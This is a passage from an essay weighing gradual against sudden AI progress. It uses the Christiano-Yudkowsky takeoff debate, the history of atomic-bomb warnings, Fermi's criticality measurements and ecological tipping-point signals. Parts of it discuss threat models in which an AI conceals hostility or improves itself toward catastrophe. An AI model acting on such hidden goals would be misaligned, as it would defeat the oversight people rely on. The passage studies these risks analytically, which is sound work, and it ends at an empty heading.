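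The point about regulation is weaker for work that needs no licence, such as writing software or advertisements, where the effects of AI should show up fairly soon. The point about concealment assumes that the AI is already hostile and good at hiding it, and that no earlier system was caught trying to hide its hostility.

A related objection is that steady improvement on an AI benchmark doesn't show when a model will become useful. Language models learn to predict text, and researchers can score their predictions with a number that falls as the predictions improve. On one such benchmark, OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend. But the writer Gwern pointed out that nobody could tell from the scores alone that a model at 0.80 would be useful, while one at 0.90 would be largely useless and one at 0.95 a toy. Developers may have trusted the trend, but they could not have said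 in advance how large a model had to be to do interesting things. Yudkowsky adds that people could use smooth trends to predict these jumps in ability if they had watched AI develop on a few other planets and knew where on the curve the jumps occur.

Christiano replied that he would happily make gradualist predictions about revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should propose a better measure if he thought these were the wrong ones. This is a reasonable demand, because a claim about sudden danger is hard to take seriously if no measurement could count against it. But the difficulty of finding a good measure is also part of the danger, because smooth trends in other measures provide little reassurance if nobody knows which one tracks the ability to cause a catastrophe.

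### Whether AI progress would be smooth at all

Yudkowsky also doubts that the underlying progress will be gradual, and he too cites human evolution as an example of a jump. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to spaceships. That second step took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since 1955 would be about a year, although Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison forced.

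Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could make their descendants much better at both. Similarly, a company that had neglected to set up a sales department would see its sales leap once it did. AI developers do care about usefulness, and would not leave such easy improvements unmade for long. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since people are deliberately trying to make AI general, but he sees no reason to expect that an AI with most of a human's breadth and depth will appear first and have a modest effect. Christiano's answer seems to greatly weaken the chimpanzee example, but it does not show that the last improvements to an AI will matter no more than the earlier ones.

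The sharpest disagreement is about AI that improves AI. Christiano argues that before there is an AI that is great at self-improvement, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replies with an example from nuclear physics. The average number of new neutrons per old one in a chain reaction is the multiplication factor, *k*. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is

starting number × *k*ⁿ

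A 0.2 per cent difference in *k* can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or runs away. After 10,000 generations, only about one neutron in 22,000 remains if *k* is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start if *k* is 1.001.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that the comparison fits, because discoveries don't decay as neutrons do. An AI that helps a programmer work faster already speeds up AI research a little. Later systems could take over more of the work until no human labour was needed, and the last step, from very little human labour to none, might not make much difference. That seems a more realistic account of research, where junior staff often do a large share of the work before they can do all of it. But it doesn't show how fast the change would be. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that one stage will come before another, they imagine a gap of five years,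 when it might be five days.

We can't easily tell from experience so far whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right, because their predictions are much the same until shortly before the end. Christiano expects steady growth that accelerates, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until the catastrophe.

Gradual progress may not be safer, either. In the same debate, a commenter called Raemon found Christiano's world potentially more frightening, because weak and unremarkable AI systems might kill everyone before anyone had built a superintelligence. If people dealt with those systems, they would still face later, more capable ones, which might need a different solution. People can therefore fix a real but milder problem without learning how to deal with the more capable systems that follow.

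### Diffusion as a source of time

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for faster progress in AI itself than Hanson does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, individual decisions to adopt a product, and *diffusion*, the broader spread of its use through society. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in AI methods need not cause sudden economic change.

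Their main historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric generators had little visible effect on productivity. Owners gained little from replacing steam power with electricity in existing factories. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers.

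New technology spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals that adopted a newer tool for predicting sepsis found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. A program that learned games by playing against itself needed only hours, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because safety limited how quickly each round of testing could expand.

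These delays let people find and correct faults while the damage is limited. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators afterwards introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Hanson expects this pattern of a sizeable accident followed by a specific remedy.

People use AI less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT users first got access to slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent used one on any given day. They say that a company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but most of them will take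 much longer to make real use of it.

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start could still be followed by a transformation of a quite different kind. The adoption figures also describe average use, while a single user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the last point. In May 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which separates their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. The argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, which gives workers and employers decades to adapt. Slow diffusion does not provide that time against a criminal with a capable model because, as they write, an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations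 adopt a tool. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

They think there is little time to prepare for misuse, because models anyone can download and run are at most a few months behind the best ones, and that restricting access would therefore delay misuse by only months. They want governments to spend on stronger defences now, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their security flaws, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They therefore support preparing before a catastrophe, although they oppose strict controls on AI companies that are based only on anticipated harm.

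Narayanan and Kapoor draw some confidence from earlier cyberattacks. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and because anyone could use them, defenders made them part of their routine. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, but those attacks were survivable, so society could learn from them. They point out that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that each of these is a place to intervene. These obstacles make a sudden catastrophe less likely, but they would offer less protection if AI helped attackers overcome them.

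The diffusion argument also hardly applies to harm that an AI might cause inside the company developing it. A company can let a new system write its code or run its experiments long before customers see it, and this use would not depend on hospitals or factories reorganising. That counts against the 2025 guide's claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would become superintelligent, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way.

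## What warning there was before the atomic bomb

Gradualists treat the atomic bomb's sudden increase in power as a rare exception, while catastrophists treat it as proof that a technology can jump. How much warning people had is a separate question, which we can answer in some detail from the lectures, patents and recollections of the physicists involved.

### The jump in power and the cost

Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the first atomic bombs at about 4,500 times the strength of TNT. This jump is estimated to equal seven thousand years of earlier progress, assuming an exponential trend. A linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than three thousand years. The figure of 4,500 is if anything too low,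 because AI Impacts counted the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the weight of the explosive for the others.

The finding that explosive energy did not clearly become cheaper rests partly on an anecdote. Just before take-off, an admiral asked Charles Sweeney, who flew the Nagasaki mission, whether he knew what his bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. That is about $335 million in 2014 dollars, for a bomb with the force of some 20,000 tons of TNT:

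$335 million ÷ 20,000 tons ≈ $16,800 per ton

The same energy cost about $10,500 from TNT and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate, which armies often mixed with TNT. Spreading the cost of the research and the factories over the nine bombs that existed by the 1946 tests raises the atomic figure to about $111,000 per ton.

These numbers are rough. The TNT price comes from a congressional hearing around the end of the First World War. AI Impacts lacked a long series of prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity in cost. It puts a recent American plan to build or refurbish 3,000 weapons at very roughly $400 per ton. If that figure is even roughly right, nuclear weapons resembled Grace's turbojet cars in one respect. The first ones were no better value than what they replaced, and the large gains came later.

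This partly supports the gradualists, since some theories of gradual progress predict smooth changes in cost much more strongly than smooth gains in power per kilogram. But the danger came from how much explosive power a single aircraft could carry, which someone watching only the price of explosive energy would have missed. A B-29 could carry about nine tonnes of ordinary bombs, so matching the bomb that Sweeney dropped would have taken more than 2,000 B-29s.

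### Energy without a way to release it

Scientists discussed atomic energy in public for four decades before anyone could release it on a large scale. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the discussion from Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity in 1896. By 1903 Frederick Soddy was describing the Earth as a storehouse of explosives far stronger than any in use, perhaps lacking only a detonator.

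Measurements had shown that the energy was real, whereas a catastrophist in 1870 had only the sun as evidence. Also in 1903, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. Around 1915 Soddy equated the energy in a pound of matter with 150 tons of dynamite, and in 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons told the British Association that radium held 2.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Anyone who followed the subject could therefore have known, a generation before the bomb, that an atomic explosive would be enormously stronger than a chemical one, if one was possible at all.

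Nobody knew how to release the energy quickly. Radioactive atoms break up at fixed rates, and every attempt to change those rates had failed. Soddy saw that, unlike in a chemical explosion, the breakup of one radioactive atom did not set off the next.

In *The World Set Free*, which H. G. Wells wrote in 1913, scientists learn to make matter radioactive in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie actually discovered artificial radioactivity in early 1934. The near match in dates was presumably luck, but the novel later mattered a good deal to the physicist Leo Szilard.

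Ernest Rutherford said in April 1914 that the prospect of controlling radioactive decay did not then look at all promising. He later told his friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it should have happened long ago on a planet as old as Earth. This is a good argument against a reaction that ordinary rock could start by itself, but it does not apply to one that needs materials purified and arranged in ways that do not occur in nature, as the bomb did.

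Ernest Rutherford's best-known dismissal of atomic energy came in September 1933, when he said that anyone who expected to use it was "talking moonshine". In the fuller version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited this to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. He was right about the means available then. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms the year before by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it released. Another version, quoted in a footnote to Leo Szilard's memoirs, has him add, wrongly, that people were unlikely ever to get commercially valuable energy from the atom. Many of his peers shared this doubt, including Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*.

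### Szilard's idea

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that he was crossing a London street when he thought of an element that would emit two neutrons for each one it absorbed. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. A large enough mass of such an element would sustain a chain reaction, in which one atom breaking up would set off the next.

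In spring 1934 Szilard applied for a patent describing the chain reaction and the idea of a critical mass. He had read Wells's novel in 1932 and taken it purely as fiction, but because of it he now understood what a chain reaction could lead to. He therefore assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, the only way to keep it secret.

This was an unusually good theoretical warning, but Szilard could do little with it. He did not know which element would work. His first candidate, beryllium, looked suitable only because physicists were using a wrong value for the mass of helium. He wanted £2,000 to have someone test all 92 elements in turn, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Szilard says that none of the physicists were enthusiastic about the idea.

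It may be fortunate that Weizmann failed, because investigating a danger of this kind also brought it closer. A search through every element would have included uranium, which Szilard had named in his first application as unstable enough to be of interest. If the search had uncovered fission in 1935, Germany would have had several years of peace to exploit it.

Others reached the same idea independently. Irène Joliot-Curie and her husband Frédéric shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in chemistry for their work on artificial radioactivity. In the second half of their lecture, *Conférence Nobel (1935)*, Frédéric said that researchers would probably learn to produce explosive transmutations that spread as chain reactions. If these spread to all the elements of the planet, he said, the result would be a cataclysm, perhaps like the sudden flaring of a star. He hoped researchers would take the necessary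 precautions.

By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up. His last candidate, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Sixteen days later Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the Berlin experiments that revealed fission, in which a uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can break in two. Szilard telegraphed the Admiralty on 26 January 1939 to cancel his letter.

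### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard expected at once that the fragments of uranium would emit neutrons, since they would be too heavy for their electric charge. He wanted to keep this from the Germans. While Szilard was in bed with a fever, Enrico Fermi independently thought of the same possibility and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi to keep it secret, because it might lead to bombs. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

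The two of them went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it, and that he would be excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

Yudkowsky has told this story several times. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he writes that Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, but Fermi had only made a quick guess that one would probably not happen. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from Szilard's idea of 1933 to the conversation of 1939. This makes it look as if Fermi was rejecting someone else's new idea, when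 he had come to it himself and was about to test it. They also write that Fermi wanted to publish and lost the argument. In Szilard's account, Fermi won it in 1939, and secrecy came only later. Fermi at first agreed to hold back their results, but on 18 March a French team that included Joliot published the same finding in *Nature*. Fermi then insisted on publishing, the head of the department sided with him, and the Columbia papers appeared on 15 April.

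Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument Fermi could have had for his low figure. He at least had a reason to be unsure, since nobody had yet seen fission emit neutrons. A chain reaction also depended on how many neutrons were emitted, and Fermi later explained that a slightly higher or lower probability of emission could have decided whether one was possible. But Szilard's argument about the weight of the fragments was a reason to go well above ten per cent, and Fermi seems to have underrated it.

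The mistake did not last long. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's experiment soon showed them too. The story is therefore weak evidence that experts fail to recognize a development until it arrives. Rabi's reply holds up better, because it does not depend on who was right about the physics. Szilard remembered his lasting disagreement with Fermi in similar terms. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

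The reaction of physicists in general is better evidence of poor foresight. Badash and colleagues found that fission still came as a shock to them after four decades of talk about atomic energy. During 1939 it became common knowledge that a tremendously destructive bomb was now closer to reality. Yet nuclear physicists mostly thought it too distant to consider carefully, and supposed that the next generation would build it, if anyone did, when in fact it took less than seven years.

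### A bomb on paper

In 1939 there were sound reasons to doubt that an atomic bomb was possible. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a plain block of the metal to sustain a chain reaction. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* explained why mixing in water to slow the neutrons would not produce a powerful bomb either. The reaction would be so slow that the uranium would fly apart after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary high explosive, and nobody had any reason to build a bomb that weak.

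Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote the memorandum in March 1940. They asked what would happen in pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. Peierls had published a theory of critical mass the previous autumn without putting in any numbers, because physicists still knew them only roughly, as the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts. The two men now put them in:

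1. A neutron travels about 2.6 centimetres through the metal before it splits a nucleus.
2. The critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
3. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.
4. Each step in the chain takes a few billionths of a second, so much of the energy is released before the metal can expand.

They concluded that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

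They assumed a uranium nucleus was about three times easier for a neutron to hit than it is, so the true distance in step 1 was about three times longer than their figure. The critical radius is proportional to that distance, and the critical mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so their estimate of the mass was about 27 times too low. With the correct number, their theory gives around 16 kilograms, which made the bomb much harder to build but still possible. So a theoretical warning can be right about a danger but very wrong about a quantity that determines how soon it arrives.

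The memorandum helped to start the British atomic project and then the Manhattan Project, according to the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*. Frisch and Peierls asked for secrecy because even a rumour might lead a German scientist to the same idea. Physicists in Britain and America stopped publishing on the subject, so the open discussion of 1939 ended just as the danger became concrete, and most people first heard of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

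### Two discontinuities

Katja Grace argues on the AI Impacts blog that comparisons between AI and the bomb tend to confuse two discontinuities. One is the step from chemical to nuclear energy, which made the whole technology thousands of times stronger within a few years. The other occurs inside a single device. Little happens as people add fissile material until it reaches critical mass, and then the reaction runs much faster than people can act.

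The jump of seven thousand years came mainly from the energy gap, for which Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI to a nuclear pile is about the chain reaction, but Grace points out that older explosives also worked by chain reactions and still improved gradually. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if atomic bombs had improved gradually over that period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of ordinary progress.

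Her argument is convincing about the size of the jump, but the chain reaction may still have affected how much warning there was. If armies had used weak atomic bombs in 1941 and moderately powerful ones in 1943, the jump would still have been enormous by AI Impacts' measure, but everyone would have seen the danger coming. The energy gap explains most of the discontinuity, while the critical mass helps to explain why there was no milder precedent in the last few years before the bomb.

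In her 2020 review, Grace lists two further features that may have contributed to the jump. By the time people understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. This spending complicates Christiano's expectation that heavy investment makes jumps less likely. When the intermediate steps are no easier to reach than the first strong version, heavy investment mostly shortens the wait for that version.

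Fission bombs, such as the one dropped on Hiroshima, were a milder precedent for the hydrogen bomb. By weight, the best nuclear weapons of 1960 were about five million times as strong as TNT and over a thousand times as strong as the bombs of 1945.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Some of the physicists who built the bomb also feared that an explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air, according to the essay *On AI Doom*. The heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world.

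The fear of a runaway reaction had a long history. Rutherford joked in 1903 that a suitable detonator might send a wave of disintegration through all matter, and people later credited him with the idea that some fool in a laboratory could blow up the universe. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston considered whether hydrogen fusion might get out of control and detonate all the water on Earth, but thought the chance too remote to take seriously. In his 1935 lecture, Joliot correctly forecast an explosive chain reaction but wrongly forecast that it would spread to the whole planet. Before anyone knew the mechanism, people had no good way to tell which forecast to believe.

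By the time of the Manhattan Project, physicists could calculate whether a reaction would spread through the air. It would spread only if fusion heated the burning region faster than the region lost energy, chiefly as radiation, and they calculated that the losses would be larger. After the war, a letter in TIME's *Letters, Dec. 24, 1945* (1945) assured readers that scientists had carefully considered a disastrous chain reaction and that there was "no known or foreseeable way of starting one". It also denied a report that Fermi had bet on worldwide disaster at the New Mexico test.

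No series of smaller trials could have replaced the calculation. Chemical explosives heat the air to thousands of degrees, whereas Frisch and Peierls expected an atomic bomb to reach a temperature like that inside the sun. Centuries of chemical explosions were therefore no evidence about the danger of igniting the atmosphere. Rutherford's argument from the age of the planet was no evidence either, because ordinary events on Earth do not heat air that much. Testing a smaller atomic bomb might not have settled the question, since a reaction that dies out in a small volume of hot air might still spread from a larger one. The first full test could therefore have caused the catastrophe without any warning from earlier explosions.

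Frisch and Peierls were competent physicists, but an error in one number made their estimate of the critical mass wrong by a factor of 27. Since errors that large are possible, a calculation that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere would be reassuring only if the energy losses far exceeded the gains, or if independent checks had made such an error unlikely.

### Who was warned, and how early

The length of the warning before Hiroshima varied from four decades to nothing, depending on who one was.

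| Who | What they had to go on | Since | Time before Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of Soddy, and later of Wells | The amount of energy, with no way to release it | 1903 | 42 years |
| Szilard and the few people he told | A mechanism, with no element that would work | September 1933 | Almost 12 years |
| Anyone who read physics journals | Proof that splitting uranium releases neutrons | Spring 1939 | Just over 6 years |
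| A few British scientists and officials | A rough design with estimated effects | March 1940 | Over 5 years |
| Witnesses of the New Mexico test | A full-scale explosion in a desert | July 1945 | 3 weeks |
| The people of Hiroshima | Nothing | – | None |

Almost all of these warnings were theoretical, and none was a less harmful event of the same kind. The New Mexico test came closest, but only people inside the project knew what it was, so the public had no clear signal of the danger until the bombing of Hiroshima.

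The earliest warnings were the least usable. Soddy's readers could learn that the danger was enormous, but not whether it was ten years away or a thousand, or what to do about it. Szilard's warning was specific enough to justify secrecy and a search, but he still could not raise £2,000. In 1939 people first had a claim they could test in an afternoon, and in 1940 they had one a government could plan around. The practical lead time was about six years, and secrecy kept most of it from everyone outside the project.

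Frisch and Peierls argued that Britain should start work on a bomb at once. They thought separating enough uranium would take several months even in the best case, so Britain would be too late if it waited until it knew that Germany had a bomb. They suggested watching German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, who had invented the best separation method, but warned that a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. The work actually took more than five years, so the case for starting early was stronger than they realized.

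The scientists who warned of a German atomic bomb were right that such a weapon could be built, but Germany never came close to building one. The people who took the warning most seriously built the bomb themselves.

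## Sudden effects with a measurable approach

No weak atomic bomb preceded the strong ones, but the physicists who built them could measure a quantity that changed gradually and showed, without any explosion, how close they were to a chain reaction. If a similar quantity underlies dangerous abilities in AI, people could have good warning without any small disasters, provided they know what to measure.

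### Counting neutrons

A chain reaction dies out if the multiplication factor *k*, the number of new neutrons per old one, is below 1, but it does not die out at once. A few uranium atoms split by themselves and release stray neutrons. If *k* is 0.9, 100 of these lead to 90 more, then 81, then about 73. Adding up the generations gives the total number of neutrons for each stray one, which physicists call the multiplication, *M*:

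*M* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

When *k* is 0.9, *M* is 10. When *k* is 0.99, *M* is 100. As *k* approaches 1, *M* grows without limit.

Most of the rise therefore comes at the end, so the neutron count is easy to misread. *Subcritical Multiplication*, from a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives the example of a reactor that starts at 50 counts per second and goes critical when an operator has pulled the control rods out by about 13 inches. At 6 inches, almost half that distance, the count is only 86. It reaches 192 at 10 inches and 500 at 12 inches.

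Plotting the inverse of the count solves this problem. Since 1/*M* equals 1 − *k*, it shows how far the reactor is from criticality. In the same example it falls from 1 to 0.58, then to 0.26 and 0.10, and a line through the points shows roughly where it will reach zero.

Enrico Fermi's team used this method in Chicago in November 1942, when they stacked graphite and uranium in a squash court to make the first nuclear reactor, known as the pile. Every night they left an indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity. The activity would have grown with the square of the pile's radius even in material that could only just sustain a reaction at infinite size. They removed this effect by dividing the squared radius by the activity. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the results, some of which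 are below.

| Layers in the pile | Activity of the foil (counts per minute) | Squared radius ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | Grows without limit | – |

The last column falls to zero at about layer 56, where the pile went critical. Predictions of this point became more accurate as the pile grew. A straight line through the values for layers 25 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 50, one through 45 and 51 at layer 54, and one through 51 and 54 at layer 56. The early predictions were too low, which was the safer error because it would have made the team cautious too soon.

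The measurements also corrected the theory. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, reports that the pile went critical at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had required. A team relying on those estimates without measuring could have reached criticality by accident. Fermi's team put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile well before the critical layer and removed them once a day to check the pile's progress toward criticality.

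Fermi knew what to expect when his team started the pile on 2 December. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) describes how he ordered the last control rod out a little at a time, each time pointing correctly to where the pen would level off on the graph. In the afternoon he announced that the next move would make the reaction sustain itself and that the curve would keep climbing. He had the pile shut down after 28 minutes, and a guard asked one of the departing scientists whether something had happened inside.

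### A minute or a microsecond

The team had time to act because the reaction grew slowly even after the pile went critical. With all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled roughly once a minute. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom at once, but a small percentage come out later. Close to criticality, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows.

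A bomb does not depend on delayed neutrons. Reed (2017), in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, gives the time between generations as about 10 nanoseconds. *Time of Reaction* puts a whole explosion at about 80 generations, or roughly a microsecond. If each split atom splits two more, 80 doublings would split nearly all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. More than 99 per cent of the splitting would happen in the last seven generations, which take about 70 nanoseconds, too short a time for anyone to use a warning.

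A useful warning about a bomb therefore has to come before anyone assembles the critical mass, and the inverse count can provide one. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes how physicists at Los Alamos measured neutron multiplication in small spheres of enriched uranium in 1944 and 1945, making larger ones as more metal arrived. The first sphere weighed 525 grams and the largest 14 or 15 kilograms. Estimates of the critical mass from the smallest spheres varied widely, but those from the largest were much better. Using the best of the wartime data, Hutchinson and colleagues get about 51 kilograms for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235, against a modern value of 46. So measurements on less than a third of a critical mass could predict the full amount to within about 10 per cent.

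The same laboratory also had accidents that this method could not prevent. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a ball of plutonium to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped one onto the assembly, which went far beyond criticality, and he died 28 days later. The following year Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a reflector apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Both men understood criticality well, but each slip covered all the remaining distance to it at once. An inverse count helps only if people approach the danger in steps smaller than the distance that remains.

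After Slotin's death, Los Alamos required its staff to work by remote control, to predict the critical point from measurements below it, and to assemble material slowly enough for a person to respond. The last requirement could matter just as much for other technologies. A measurement taken after each step is more useful when the next step adds one layer of material than when it adds twenty.

### Slowing down before a tipping point

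With the pile, physicists knew which quantity led to the sudden effect. Ecologists and climate scientists often don't know this for the systems they study, some of which can also change abruptly. In a shallow lake, for instance, water plants hold down the mud and help keep the water clear. As fertiliser washes in from the fields, the water may stay clear for years until the plants can no longer cope, and then quickly turn murky. Reducing the fertiliser to its previous level may not bring the plants back.

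In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed that many such systems give the same kind of warning, even if nobody has a good model of them. Near a tipping point, a system should recover more slowly from small shocks, which mathematicians call *critical slowing down*. The lake is like a ball in a bowl that gradually becomes shallower. The ball stays at the bottom, so its usual position gives little warning, but it takes longer to roll back after each push.

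Suppose a storm disturbs the lake and a fraction *r* of the disturbance is still there a month later. If *r* is 0.5, half is gone after one month and three quarters after two. If *r* is 0.9, more than a third is left after nine months, and by then other storms have added to it. This has two effects that people can measure without disturbing the lake themselves. Each month's reading resembles the last one more closely, which statisticians call a rise in autocorrelation, and the readings vary more widely. With random shocks of constant size, the relation is:

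variance of the readings = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − *r*²)

The variance of the readings is 1.3 times that of the shocks when *r* is 0.5, about 5 times when *r* is 0.9, and about 50 times when *r* is 0.99. It grows because old shocks persist and add up as *r* approaches 1, much as chains of neutrons do when *k* approaches 1.

The best evidence that these warning signals work outside computer models comes from an experiment on a whole lake. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers gradually added large predatory fish to a lake over three years to upset its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The expected signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete. But the food web was already reorganising by then, so the time left to prevent the change may have been much shorter than a year. The researchers also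 had the advantage of knowing in advance which lake to watch and why.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* that the usual signals can be absent even in fairly simple ecosystem models. A system with several parts may recover slowly from some disturbances and quickly from others, so someone who counts the wrong species can miss the signal. They conclude that predicting whether signals will come first requires detailed knowledge of the approaching collapse, and that people often get this knowledge only afterwards.

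The signals can also fail because events move too quickly. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* tested whether such signals could have warned European countries of the second wave. Most indicators did not rise reliably, and many clearly fell. Simulations suggested that the epidemic had too little time to settle after the first wave before conditions changed again. The theory behind the signals assumes a system pushed slowly towards its limit, which may poorly describe many of the dangers people most want to foresee.

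The signals also give false alarms. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip. The formula above suggests one reason, because variance also rises if the shocks get bigger. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that variability in financial markets had risen before every known crash it examined, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed. It found no critical slowing down before the crashes, so the rising variability probably had some other cause.

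Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that warning signals can look better than they are because researchers often start with a system known to have collapsed and then search its past for signs. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, without approaching any tipping point. When they looked only at the runs that had collapsed, the usual statistics gave false alarms more often than they should have. Evidence from Wilbur Wright's forecast about flying has the same weakness.

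Newer methods try to distinguish the signal of an approaching tipping point from an ordinary trend. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) scores how steadily variance rises, where 1 means it rises at every step. The highest average score in his simulations, 0.87, came from a system that had no tipping point and simply became noisier. Near a tipping point, variance should follow a curve that rises towards infinity, so his own method raises an alarm only when such a curve fits the data much better than a straight line does.

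In simulations, Masuda's method detected the tipping point in advance in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, and it raised no alarms in two systems without one. It was much worse at predicting where the tipping point lay. Depending on the system, between 21 and 91 per cent of its estimates were off by no more than a tenth of the distance from the starting point to the tipping point. In the system he examined most closely, estimates from very early alarms were much too close to the starting point, as were those from early measurements of the Chicago pile. These are good results for a method that uses only variance, but simulated data are cleaner than most real data. For lakes, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

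Researchers hoped that critical slowing down would let people detect a sudden change without understanding its mechanism. The tests suggest that this works only sometimes, and that people need to know a good deal about the mechanism to tell when. This makes a general alarm for AI based on irregularities in its progress look less promising.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

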